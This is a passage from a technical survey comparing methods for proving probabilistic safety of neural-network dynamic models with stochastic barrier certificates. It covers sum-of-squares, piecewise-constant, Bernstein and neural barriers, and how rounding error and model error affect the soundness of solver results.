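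Barriers avoid a problem with local stability proofs, in which a function can pass the decrease test even though the system is unstable. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) gives the unstable system xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ as an example. The function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 is non-negative and decreases at every step from a non-zero state between −1/2 and 1/2, because it has a local maximum at zero. Stability methods need a second program to rule this out, but a barrier program doesn't, because it already requires B to be low on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set.

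### How large a barrier program would be

For a network dynamic model with n state variables and M neurons, a barrier of degree 4 needs a dense Gram matrix with C(n + M + 2, 2) rows. The smaller cart-and-pole network of Mazouz and colleagues has four state variables and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, so the matrix has 8,911 rows and there are 13.6 million coefficient equations. Linear bounds need 45 rows and 495 equations per region. Splitting by layers does not help because the network has only one hidden layer.

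In deeper networks it does help, because the growth condition preserves the chain structure. B(x) involves only the inputs, and the average of B after the step involves only the last layer. Each block has 231 rows when the layers have ten neurons, regardless of the number of layers, but would have more than 500,000 rows if they had 512.

With a quadratic barrier, the Gram matrix for the same cart-and-pole network would have only 133 rows. Korda's times suggest that such a program is solvable, but its multipliers might be too simple to give a useful β, as the 0.45 in the example shows. Nobody seems to have tried it on a network dynamic model.

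### A polynomial copy of the network

The alternative is to replace the network with a polynomial p of degree k that stays within ε of it everywhere on the safe set. The next state is then p(x) + e + v, where e is an unknown error between −ε and ε. The problem no longer depends on the number of neurons and is almost the same as the polynomial case, so the degree still rises. If B has degree 4, B(p(x)) has degree 4k, and its Gram matrix has C(n + 2k, 2k) rows. The table gives the numbers for four state variables, and its last column uses the cubic estimate to express the solver's work as an equivalent number of regions with linear bounds.

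| Degree k of the copy | Rows | Equations | Equivalent number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 70 | less than 1 |
| 3 | 210 | 1,820 | 50 |
| 4 | 495 | 4,845 | 940 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10,626 | 9,900 |

These figures do not include the error e. One can account for it either by adding n variables, which makes the program even larger, or by raising β by the most that an error of ε could add to B.

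A copy of low degree can be surprisingly good. The example network is f(x) = 0.6x + 0.2|x|, and the polynomial

p(x) = 0.6x + 0.2x² + 0.025

stays within 0.025 of it on [−1, 1]. With B = x², this gives β ≈ 0.014 and a guarantee of 0.85 over ten steps, from a single region.

Improving on this is slow because polynomials approximate bends badly. For a function like |x|, the smallest possible error at degree k shrinks only in proportion to 1/k. Most of this literature uses Bernstein polynomials, which are easy to build from the function's values on a grid but converge more slowly. At the bend in the example, the Bernstein polynomial is too high by 0.1 at degree 2, 0.055 at degree 8 and 0.028 at degree 32. With several variables, the Bernstein polynomial is also larger than the one assumed in the table. A degree of 3 in each of four variables means a total degree of up to 12, and the Gram matrix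 can have 2,401 rows instead of 210. Smooth networks are much easier to approximate, because the smallest possible error falls roughly geometrically with the degree.

The error bound needs its own proof. *ReachNN* (2019) derives it from a limit on how fast the network's output can change, either directly or combined with samples, but sampling a grid takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. *POLAR* (2021) approximates each neuron separately, with a tight error bound for ReLU. The polynomial degrees multiply from layer to layer, so it has to move high-order terms into the error. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) also works neuron by neuron and obtains functions that bound the network's output from above and below.

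If the error bound is too large, the search fails. In *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a degree-3 Bernstein polynomial for an oscillator's controller left so much error that the semidefinite program returned an empty safe set. The remedies were to raise the degree to 5 or 7, or to divide the state space into boxes and use a low-degree polynomial in each, which reintroduces separate regions.

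Polynomial copies have had the most success with controllers. In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations*, Sha, Chen and colleagues (2021) compute candidate barriers from the copy and check them with a solver for logical formulas over the real numbers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) alternate between training the controller and searching for a barrier by SOS programming. When the search fails, they use the failed barrier as a penalty in the next round of training. They report results for systems with up to 12 state variables.

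Continuous time probably explains much of that reach. If the control input enters the equations linearly, a barrier of degree 4 and a copy of degree 3 give a condition of degree 6, which has 455 rows for 12 variables. A discrete-time model of the same size would need degree 12 and 18,564 rows.

### Choosing between the three

| | Linear bounds | Exact ReLU encoding | Polynomial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
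| Larger network | Looser lines, same program per region | More variables in the program | Same program, but the error is harder to bound |
| More state variables | Exponentially more regions, each with a larger constraint | A few more variables | Larger Gram matrix, harder error bound |
| Where tightness is lost | Between the lines | In multipliers of low degree | In the error ε, mostly at bends |
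| Regions | Needed | Optional | Needed if a low degree is not accurate enough |

Linear bounds are the best choice for a wide or deep ReLU network with two to four state variables, because an exact encoding would have to represent thousands of neurons and a polynomial copy would have to fit many bends. The exact encoding is better for narrow networks with a few dozen neurons. It is also worth trying with a quadratic barrier when there are too many state variables for a grid, as on the six-variable acrobot, where linear bounds gave at most 0.088 for a single step. A polynomial copy suits smooth networks with few state variables, and controllers in known continuous-time systems.

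The exact encoding also combines well with regions, because most neurons are stable within a small region and stable neurons need no variable. Newton and Papachristodoulou already use interval bounds to simplify the constraints of stable neurons. If m neurons remain unstable, the constraint has n + m variables, compared with 2n for linear bounds. When m is at most n, the exact encoding is therefore no larger than the linear one, and it avoids the error introduced by the gap between the upper and lower bounds. A program could choose the smaller encoding in each region, although this combination appears to be untested.

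## Keeping the linear bounds and changing the barrier

An exact encoding or a polynomial copy changes how the program represents the network, while the barrier stays a polynomial. Another approach keeps the linear bounds on each region and replaces the polynomial barrier. The simplest replacement is a piecewise-constant barrier, which assigns one number to each region. Mazouz and colleagues developed it in the 2024 paper already mentioned for its polynomial results. The journal *Automatica* published the paper in 2026.

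### One number per region

Let B equal bᵢ on region i and 1 on the unsafe set. The average of B after one step from a state x is then a weighted sum:

E[B(f(x) + v)] = Σⱼ bⱼTⱼ(x) + Tᵤ(x)

Here Tⱼ(x) and Tᵤ(x) are the probabilities of landing in region j and in the unsafe set. A polynomial B has to be expanded at f(x) + v, which brings in powers of the network's output and the extra variable y. If B is instead constant on each region, no expansion is needed and the network affects only the probabilities. These do not depend on the unknown constants bᵢ, so a program can bound them before searching for the bᵢ.

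The linear bounds on f make this possible because they confine the output on region i to a known range. If the noise components are independent, the probability of landing in a box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, one per coordinate. Each factor is largest when the output is as close as possible to the middle of the box along that coordinate, and smallest when it is farthest away. This gives lower and upper limits on Tⱼ(x) for every pair of regions.

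Let Pᵢ be the set of all probability distributions p that respect these limits for region i. The program is to minimise η + βN such that

- 0 ≤ bᵢ ≤ 1 for every region i
- bᵢ ≤ η for every region i that touches X₀
- Σⱼ bⱼpⱼ + pᵤ ≤ bᵢ + β for every region i and every p in Pᵢ

The true probabilities at any state in region i belong to Pᵢ, so the last line implies the growth condition there. Since B is constant on each region, only the range of the outputs matters, not how they vary with x. α-CROWN usually optimizes for the best worst-case values, which is therefore a sensible objective here, although it can be the wrong one for a polynomial barrier.

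Take the worked example f(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x) − 0.4·ReLU(−x) with a single cut at 0.5. The output lies between −0.4 and 0.4 on the left-hand region and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the right-hand one. From the left, the system lands in the right-hand region with probability at most 0.159, and it practically never leaves the safe set. From the right, it becomes unsafe with probability at most 0.0228 and lands on the left with probability at least 0.0013. With b = 0 on the left and b = r on the right, the conditions are

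0.159r ≤ β

0.0228 + 0.9759r ≤ r + β

Both hold with equality at r ≈ 0.124 and β ≈ 0.0198, which gives a ten-step guarantee of 0.80. With the same two regions and linear bounds, the guarantee is 0.12 for x² and about 0.84 for x⁴. A second cut at 0.75 raises the piecewise-constant barrier's guarantee to 0.98, with the values 0, 0.013 and 0.074. The cut does not improve the guarantee for x⁴, because the left-hand region determines its β.

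### Three ways to find the numbers

The last constraint multiplies unknown values by unknown probabilities and covers infinitely many distributions. Mazouz and colleagues offer three ways round this.

The first method uses linear programming duality. For fixed values bⱼ, finding the worst p in Pᵢ is a linear program, and its maximum equals the minimum of a second linear program. Adding the second program's variables to the outer program gives a single linear program with an exact solution. This program is large because each region needs about two new variables for every other region, which comes to about 11.5 million new variables for 2,400 regions.

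The second way collects counterexamples:

1. Choose one distribution from each Pᵢ.
2. Find the best values bᵢ for the distributions collected so far.
3. For each region, find the worst distribution for these values. Give every target its minimum probability, then hand out the rest to the targets with the highest B first.
4. Add any distribution that raises B by more than the current β, and return to step 2. If there are none, stop.

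This also reaches the exact optimum, and it must end because each Pᵢ has finitely many corners. Its drawback is the memory needed to store the distributions.

The third way, gradient descent, stores none of them. The loss η + βN is a convex function of the values bᵢ, so the algorithm computes the worst distributions, adjusts the values to reduce the loss, and moves any that leave the interval from 0 to 1 back into it. The plain gradient depends only on the worst region, so Mazouz and colleagues use a smoother loss to which all regions contribute. Knowing when to stop is hard. On a two-variable linear system with 64 regions, gradient descent stopped at 0.952, while the exact optimum was 0.992.

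For a linear system with obstacles and 5,890 regions, the dual program took 8,192 seconds, the counterexample method took 458 and gradient descent took 134. On the pendulum network with 480 regions, however, the dual program was faster than the counterexample method, taking 29 seconds compared with 43 seconds for 300 rounds of counterexamples.

### The comparison with sums of squares

Mazouz and colleagues compared both kinds of barrier over ten steps. The last column gives the total time for the transition probabilities and the search. The search used the dual program for the pendulum and gradient descent for the rest.

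| System | SOS bound | SOS time | Piecewise-constant bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum network, 480 regions | 0.999 (degree 4) | 187.6 s | above 0.999 | 37.8 + 29.4 s |
| Two-variable linear system, two obstacles | 0.075 (degree 30) | 197 s | 0.929 (5,890 regions) | 180 + 134 s |
| Unicycle, four variables | 0 (degrees 2 and 4) | 52 and 91 min | 0.998 (2,400 regions) | 33 + 1 min |
| Quadrotor, six variables | 0.900 (degree 8) | 2.4 h | 0.912 (46,656 regions) | 0.1 + 2.7 h |
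| The same with two obstacles | 0 (degrees 4 and 8) | up to 2.4 h | 0.900 (46,656 regions) | 0.1 + 2.7 h |
| Quadrotor, eight variables | 0 (degree 2) | 4.1 h | 0.560 (128,000 regions) | 0.7 + 10.9 h |

Only the pendulum model is a neural network. Neither method needed 480 regions for it, and the gap between their times is smaller with 120. With 120 regions, the polynomial reached 0.999 in 7.7 seconds, and the constants did at least as well in 6.9 seconds.

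These pendulum guarantees look far better than those of 2022, when a five-layer network had a safety bound of 0.172 for a single step. Much of the difference comes from an easier test, which starts the pendulum within 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) of zero instead of within 5 degrees. For a barrier like (angle/12°)⁴, this alone lowers η from 0.03 to about 0.000005. The noise is also weak, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the edge of the safe set is 21 standard deviations from the middle. Near zero, such noise adds only about 0.00002 per step to that barrier. A guarantee of 0.999 under these conditions is not evidence that the polynomial method itself has improved.

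#### Why one polynomial fails around obstacles

The linear system with obstacles is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + vₖ, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each obstacle is a square with sides of 0.04, and the nearer one is only 0.03 from the initial set. Over that distance, B must rise from at most η on the initial set to at least 1 on the obstacle. By Bernstein's inequality, a polynomial of degree m that stays between 0 and 1 across this safe set, which is 1.5 wide, can change by at most about 0.022m over 0.03. At degree 12, η is therefore at least 0.73 and the safety bound is at most 0.27. At degree 30, the safety bound is at most 0.67.

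These limits are not strict, because a barrier may exceed 1 at safe states, which permits steeper slopes. They still fit the results of Amorese and Lahijanian on almost the same problem, which were 0.18 at degree 12 and 0.41 at degree 28. The 0.075 at degree 30 is well below both the limit and 0.41, so weak multipliers probably account for part of that failure.

A piecewise-constant barrier equals 1 on the regions that touch an obstacle and can drop to almost 0 in the next region. The regions have to be small enough to fit into the gap. The bound was 0.494 with 900 regions and 0.921 with 1,444. It then levelled off, reaching 0.938 with 24,336 regions.

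The true probability is higher, about 0.99. From the worst starting corner, the chance of hitting the nearer obstacle is about 0.007 in the first step and far smaller afterwards, because the system moves towards zero. The barrier has η close to 0 and β = 0.0062, but the safety bound counts β ten times, which puts it below the true probability. Smaller regions cannot remove this gap. Mazouz and colleagues prove only that, as the regions shrink, the best piecewise-constant bound becomes at least as good as the best bound from any continuous barrier.

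#### Doubts about the unicycle

The contrast between 0 and 0.998 on the unicycle is the most striking in the comparison, but the published details do not support it.

The safe set limits the position y to between −0.5 and 1, and the initial set is a small ball centred on the edge, at y = −0.5. The speed there is zero, so after one step y is still −0.5 plus noise, and the system is unsafe half of the time. No valid method could guarantee a safety probability above 0.5. A polynomial barrier could guarantee nothing, because it is continuous and so must be at least 1 on the edge. There must be a mistake in either the printed sets or the results.

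The reported values of β also disagree with the bounds. For 2,400 regions, β is 0.0021, which allows a bound of at most 0.979 over ten steps. Dividing β by ten would give 0.998, and the same correction makes the row for 1,800 regions consistent, so this looks like a misprint.

### Systems that move little in one step

Constants have a weakness that polynomials do not share. The growth condition must hold at every state of a region, including those on its outer face. If the system barely moves in one step, noise carries it from there into the next region about half of the time, so

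½bᵢ + ½bᵢ₊₁ ≤ bᵢ + β

and neighbouring values can differ by at most 2β. Suppose a path from the initial set to the edge of the safe set crosses k regions, including the one it starts in. B has to climb from η to 1 in k such steps, which means 1 ≤ η + 2kβ. The safety bound is then at most

1 − N/(2k)

and it is zero unless k is greater than N/2. A horizon of 1,000 steps needs more than 500 regions along every such path. Narrow regions, which noise can jump over, lead to a similar limit. For the random walk with noise of 0.1, an estimate of this kind gives about 0.82 with 100 regions, slightly less than the 0.8375 that x² gives with none.

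This casts doubt on the quadrotor results. The published model has a time step of 0.01 seconds, so ten steps cover a tenth of a second. In one step the roll angle changes by at most 0.001, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A bound of 0.912 would then need more than 50 regions on each side of zero for the roll angle alone. But the grid has 46,656 cells, which is 6⁶, so it probably has six regions per variable, and with three on each side of zero the bound should be zero. An uneven grid with enough regions for the roll angle would leave only about 400 cells for the other five variables. Perhaps the tests used a longer time step, since the accompanying simulations run for 10 seconds. Otherwise the limits on the transition probabilities must be too favourable. The two-variable linear system does not have this problem, because its distance from zero halves at every step.

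### The toolbox

StochasticBarrier.jl, which Mazouz and colleagues presented in February 2026, implements the sum-of-squares program and all three methods for constants. It computes the transition probabilities from the linear bounds that the user supplies, and it accepts only Gaussian noise with independent components.

The benchmarks cover more than 30 cases with one to six state variables. Constants did better than polynomials throughout, especially on the contracting linear systems and the unicycle. Constants were also up to a hundred times faster than polynomials on the pendulum network and the unicycle, the two systems given by linear bounds. Gradient descent was usually the fastest of the three methods, and the two exact methods gave the tightest bounds. The same group produced the 2024 comparison, partly on the same systems, so these findings are not an independent check.

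By default, the counterexample method stops after ten rounds, but the pendulum needed between 20 and 300. After an early stop, the β from step 2 covers only the distributions collected so far and may be too small. The largest increase found in step 3 is safe to use. The toolbox returns an upper bound on the increase for each region, and the user can also use these bounds to decide where to refine.

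### Linear pieces

A piecewise-linear function can be a useful barrier on the whole state space, although a single linear function cannot. *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2023) uses linear programming to search for such barriers for systems with known piecewise-linear dynamics and noise whose distribution is unknown but can be sampled.

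For one noise sample and one pair of regions, the states in the first region that land in the second form a polytope. On this polytope, B before the step and B after it are both linear in x, so duality again turns the growth condition into finitely many linear constraints. Mathiesen and colleagues require the condition to hold for every sample, with a small margin, instead of averaging over the samples. A theorem on random constraints limits the probability of noise values that would violate the condition, and the margin compensates for those values. The resulting safety bound holds with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

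For a vehicle in a side wind, a barrier with 18 pieces guaranteed a safety probability of at least 0.618 over ten steps and took 1.4 seconds to compute. With 126 pieces, the guarantee rose to 0.994 and the computation took 9.1 seconds. A degree-4 polynomial barrier found from sample averages gave no guarantee. On a one-dimensional random walk, however, the polynomial barrier guaranteed 0.910, while a barrier with seven pieces guaranteed only 0.769.

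The method should extend to networks because the conditions involved are all linear in x and y: x lies in one region, y lies between L(x) and U(x), and y plus the noise lies in another region. A barrier with linear pieces would also preserve the link between a state and its output, which is lost with constants. Nobody seems to have tried this on a network dynamic model. The number of constraints would grow with the number of samples times the square of the number of regions.

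### Bernstein polynomials

Amorese and Lahijanian keep the polynomial barrier but prove its inequalities without sums of squares. Any polynomial of degree m is a weighted sum of the Bernstein polynomials C(m, l)·xˡ(1 − x)ᵐ⁻ˡ. On the interval from 0 to 1, these are non-negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial never falls below its smallest weight. The weights depend linearly on the coefficients of B, so requiring them all to be non-negative gives a linear program.

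The test can fail for a positive polynomial. For example, x² − x + 0.3 has a minimum of 0.05, but its weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3. One remedy is to rewrite it as a polynomial of degree 5, which raises the smallest weight to 0. Another is to cut the interval in half, which gives the weights 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 on the left and their mirror image on the right, so the smallest weight equals the minimum.

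This method looks better than sums of squares in theory, but it did worse in tests. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1 over the raised degree, or 1 over the number of pieces per axis, while the known guarantee for SOS multipliers improves only logarithmically with their degree. The tests used the same two-variable linear system and a three-variable version of it, with 8 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the best bound each method reached.

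| Problem | Bernstein | Time | SOS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 0.997 | 68 s | 0.998 | 1.9 s |
| Two variables, obstacles | 0.176 | 101 s | 0.412 | 14.5 s |
| Three variables | 0.732 | 18 s | 0.997 | 37 s |
| Three variables, obstacles | 0 | 13 s | 0.298 | 91 s |

The number of constraints explains the result. A box in D variables needs (m + 1)ᴰ weights for degree m in each variable, and both remedies increase the total. On the three-variable problems, the Bernstein program ran out of memory before its bounds converged.

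Networks would make this worse because their outputs y add more variables. One could map the enclosure to a box by writing each output as yᵢ = Lᵢ(x) + sᵢ(Uᵢ(x) − Lᵢ(x)), with sᵢ between 0 and 1. For four state variables and a barrier of degree 4, each region would then need 5⁸ = 390,625 inequalities, compared with the 495 equations of the SOS constraint.

### Neural networks as barriers

A neural network barrier can curve around obstacles without a grid of constants, but training it does not prove that it satisfies the barrier conditions, which still requires a separate check afterwards.

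The 2022 method of Mathiesen and colleagues uses bound propagation for both purposes. During training, they sample states and bound the barrier network on a small box around each one. The loss combines η + βN with a penalty for violating the conditions anywhere in these boxes, and the penalty's weight increases during training. The final check is the cell-by-cell linear programming described earlier.

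On the two-variable polynomial system where SOS barriers had reached at most 0.68, a neural network barrier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons guaranteed 0.992. For a simple car model with three variables, the network guaranteed 0.870, while the SOS program either gave 0 or ran out of memory. On a linear system, the two methods gave almost equal guarantees. Training and checking the network took a few hours, while the SOS program for the linear system took minutes.

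Mazouz and colleagues later tested smaller neural barriers, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. On the pendulum network, these took more than an hour to reach 0.999, which the other methods reached in about seven seconds. Around the obstacles, they did better when the grid was coarse. Starting from 900 regions, the neural barrier guaranteed 0.792 and the constants 0.494. Starting from 1,444 or more, the constants matched or beat the neural barrier, mostly in far less time.

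Checking has become much faster for a related kind of certificate. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* deals with continuous-time systems without noise, where a control barrier function proves that some permitted control always keeps the state safe. The condition for this proof contains the gradient of B, so the method also needs linear bounds on the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer. The method bounds each matrix and then replaces the products of bounded quantities with linear functions. The next table compares the method with dReal, a solver for logical formulas over the real numbers. Each row is a different system with two to four state variables.

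| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The times cover only checking, on an old graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The barrier network in the last row is no larger than the one in the first, but checking it took three million regions, so the system matters at least as much as the size of the barrier. These proofs do not carry over to Gaussian noise, which would require averaging B over all possible next states. In discrete time, however, there is no gradient to bound and B(f(x) + v) is just a deeper network, so a faster verifier would speed up the stochastic check too.

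### What polynomials still offer

A polynomial barrier of degree 4 in four variables has 70 coefficients. It is smooth, so a controller can follow its gradient, and evaluating it doesn't require the grid that produced it. A piecewise-constant barrier for the same system is a list of thousands of values, and its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

The polynomial program also needs only a few moments of the noise, while a piecewise-constant barrier needs bounds on the transition probability for every pair of regions. The unicycle has 5.8 million pairs, and computing their bounds took 33 minutes, far longer than the search by gradient descent.

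On convex safe sets with few variables, polynomials do nearly as well as constants. They came close on the pendulum network and, at degree 36, on the two-variable linear system without obstacles. On the linear system, however, 64 constants gave the same bound in less than a tenth of a second. A polynomial may be the better choice when the system moves slowly compared with the size of the regions, because it can rise gradually within a region. For a network whose safe set contains obstacles and whose state moves clearly at each step, constants are the first thing to try.

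## When the solver's answer counts as a proof

The solver returns a barrier of any form as floating-point numbers, while the safety proof is about exact numbers. A guarantee for a real machine depends on three approximations. The solver satisfies its equations only up to a small error, the verifier rounds when it computes the linear bounds, and the network with its Gaussian noise is only a model of the machine.

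### False claims with small errors

An SDP solver stops once the coefficient equations hold to within a small error, typically 10⁻⁸ according to *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017). The Gram matrix then proves that a polynomial very close to the intended one is SOS, but the intended polynomial itself might not be.

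Roux (2022), in a talk of the same title, shows how this can go wrong. A program starts with (x₁, x₂) in a disc of radius 1.5 and repeatedly replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁. Numerical optimisation proposed

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

as a polynomial that never becomes negative while the program runs. But starting from x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, the program reaches about (−1.59, 1.59) after three passes, where p is about −2.4. The optimiser gave no warning. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, describe such results as often unreliable, including those for stochastic models.

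### From an approximate Gram matrix to an exact proof

Fortunately, an approximate answer is often enough to prove that an exact one exists. Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so one can fix B, β and the multipliers at the values the solver returned. The polynomial p that must be SOS is then known exactly, and only its Gram matrix G is slightly wrong. Martin-Dorel and Roux check it in three steps:

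1. Confirm that every monomial of p occurs in zᵀGz.
2. Compute the difference between p and zᵀGz, and spread each coefficient's error equally over the matrix entries that contribute to it. This gives a matrix E with p = zᵀ(G + E)z exactly. Let e be the size of its largest entry.
3. If G has r rows, check that its smallest eigenvalue is at least r·e.

The smallest eigenvalue of G is the minimum of uᵀGu over vectors u of length 1. Adding E changes uᵀGu by at most r·e, so if the check succeeds, G + E is positive semidefinite and p is SOS. The multipliers are simpler to check because one can define each of them by its own Gram matrix, which then only has to be positive semidefinite.

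The certificate for enclosure (b) in the worked example makes a small test case. Its smallest possible β was 0.26. Suppose that a solver works with β = 0.261 and returns the Gram matrix to four decimals:

```
 0.0843     0      −0.2083
   0       0.64    −0.6
−0.2083   −0.6      1.0833
```

The exact entries in the corners are 1/12 + 0.001, −5/24 and 13/12, so e is about 0.000033 and 3e is about 0.0001. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.00076, more than seven times 3e, so the solver's answer proves β = 0.261 even though the matrix's entries are slightly off.

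The repair works only if the solver's errors are in the equations. *Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions*, a manual page for the optimisation toolbox YALMIP, credits Löfberg (2009) with the comparison of eigenvalue and error. It also warns that some solvers work with the dual form of the problem, where the equations hold exactly but the matrix may not be quite positive semidefinite. A matrix that is not positive semidefinite does not prove that the polynomial is a sum of squares.

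Computing an eigenvalue also involves rounding, so Martin-Dorel and Roux attempt a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as RᵀR. They first subtract r·e and a further tiny amount from the diagonal. By a theorem of Rump, if the factorisation succeeds in floating-point arithmetic, the matrix with only r·e subtracted is positive semidefinite. For matrices with up to 1,000 rows and entries of ordinary size, the further amount is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and the whole test takes little time compared with solving the SDP.

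They also proved the test correct in the proof assistant Coq and ran it there. Of 18 problems about polynomial loop invariants, it proved seven within 15 minutes each, while the best other tool proved one. Three of the 18 claims were false. Checking inside Coq commonly made the whole run ten to fifty times slower, mainly because Coq had to emulate floating-point arithmetic.

*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) presents the first SDP solver with a machine-checked proof of correctness, almost 18,000 lines long and written by the AI model Claude. The proof treats floating-point operations as exact and guarantees only that the answer approximately satisfies the constraints, so a barrier computed with this solver would still need the check above.

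### Rounding to fractions

Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, produce an exact Gram matrix instead of proving that one exists. They round every entry to a fraction, then subtract the coefficient errors, spread equally as in step 2. The result represents p exactly. If the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix is at least ε, its distance from the nearest matrix that represents p is at most δ, and rounding moves it by at most τ, then

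τ² + δ² ≤ ε²

guarantees that the result is positive semidefinite. A factorisation in exact fractions confirms it. For one polynomial in three variables with a numerical lower bound of −2.11291382, they proved −35448817/16777216, or about −2.11291415. The price of a proof was 0.0000003.

Fractions can grow very long during such calculations, which is why Martin-Dorel and Roux avoid them. Still, exact checking is practical for many certificates. The verifier in *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (2026) uses only whole numbers and fractions and takes seconds. *Certifying the Rydberg-exposure limit of a globally driven controlled-Z gate* (2026), from quantum computing, checks a certificate with 2,665 Gram blocks, the same order of magnitude as a barrier program with a few thousand regions. But solving the entire SDP in exact arithmetic works only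 for small problems, according to *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019).

### Why the optimum is the hard case

All these tests except exact factorisation need some slack, and minimising β removes it. At the optimum, some constraint is usually tight, meaning that the polynomial it requires to be SOS is zero at some point. Peyrl and Parrilo point out that zᵀGz = 0 there, so every Gram matrix of the polynomial is singular, with smallest eigenvalue zero. This happens with the certificate for (b) with β = 0.26. Rounding its Gram matrix to four decimals gives a smallest eigenvalue of −0.000009, so the test fails although the claim is true.

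Computing with more digits of precision does not always help. Monniaux (2009) showed in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* that reducing systems of polynomial inequalities to SDPs generally produces degenerate problems. Monniaux and Corbineau (2011) explain that in the worst ones, the set of solutions has no interior and the numerical method itself fails.

For the growth condition, the remedy is to accept a slightly larger β. This adds the same amount to the constant term of every region's polynomial, which raises the polynomial above zero. One can solve the program once to find the best β, fix β at a slightly higher value, and solve again with no objective. Peyrl and Parrilo note that an interior-point solver then tends to return a matrix well inside the permitted set.

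A second way to use β needs no positive eigenvalue at all. The growth condition matters only for states in a region and outputs in its enclosure, both of which are bounded, so any leftover polynomial is bounded too. Take the exact certificate for (b),

(1/12)(1 − (5/2)t)² + (16/25)(x − (15/16)t)²

and round 1/12 up to 0.0834. The sum is still a sum of squares, but it is now too large by 0.000067(1 − (5/2)t)², which is at most 0.00015 for t between −0.2 and 0.4. So β = 0.26015 is proved. *Spectral gap for the cohomological Laplacian of SL_3(Z)* (2022) uses the same idea in pure mathematics: it measures the leftover in interval arithmetic and subtracts it from the constant to be proved.

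For a four-variable network and a barrier of degree 4, each region's polynomial has 495 coefficients. If each coefficient is off by 10⁻⁸ and all variables lie between −1 and 1, the errors together add at most 0.000005 to β. This is negligible over ten steps but can add up to 0.005 over 1,000 steps.

The initial set is also bounded, so η can absorb the error there. The unsafe set is unbounded, so a tiny error in a high power of x grows without limit. Adding a small multiple of zᵀz, the sum of the squared monomials, to B can create slack on the unsafe set. This raises every eigenvalue in the unsafe-set condition by that multiple, and η and β then have to be recomputed.

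High degrees make numerical problems more likely. At multiplier degree 28, Amorese and Lahijanian ran into them with sums of squares but not with Bernstein polynomials. They checked their solutions against the constraints afterwards, but left rigorous numerical accuracy out of scope. A likely cause of the problems is the scale of the variables. One coordinate of their safe set never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, so its 28th power is at most 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is smaller than a typical solver error. Rescaling each coordinate to run from −1 to 1 should help.

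### Rounding in the linear bounds

Bound propagation also rounds at every step. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), searched near the limits of what a complete verifier had certified as safe and found certified images that the classifier mislabelled. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. These were deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often ordinary networks are affected.

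The standard protection against rounding error is to round outward, with every lower bound rounded down and every upper bound rounded up. DeepPoly was designed to do this. The LiRPA toolbox that Mazouz and colleagues used runs on PyTorch, which rounds to the nearest floating-point number, so its bounds lack this protection.

Rounding error is small but not always negligible. In single precision, one operation has a relative error of up to 6·10⁻⁸. A sum of 512 products can therefore be off by about 0.00003 times the sum of their absolute values, and later layers can magnify the error. If ρ bounds the total error, replacing L with L − ρ and U with U + ρ makes the enclosure valid again. For enclosure (b) and B = x², this change raises β by about 1.25ρ.

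Only the last calculation has to be rigorous. α-CROWN can search for slopes with ordinary rounding, because any slope it chooses is valid, and a single pass with outward rounding can then compute the final bounds. Outward rounding matters most in regions where every neuron is stable. The upper and lower linear bounds coincide there, so without a margin even a tiny rounding error can put the network's output outside them.

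Rounding on the machine that runs the controller affects only the controller, since that machine never runs the dynamics model. The controller's output can depend on the hardware, because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and so round differently. In single precision, evaluating 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ from left to right gives 0, but cancelling the large numbers first gives 1. The resulting change in the control signal should be counted among the model's errors.

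### Allowing for errors in the model

If the real system's average next state differs from f(x) by at most ρ in each coordinate, widening the linear bounds by ρ covers this error too, and the soundness proof applies unchanged to the real system. The error may vary from step to step, and each region can have its own ρ, larger where there was little training data.

The cost depends on how tight the bounds were before. The table shows the ten-step guarantee in the worked example with B = x².

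| Model error ρ | Exact bounds (e) | Best single pair of lines (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.265 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0 |

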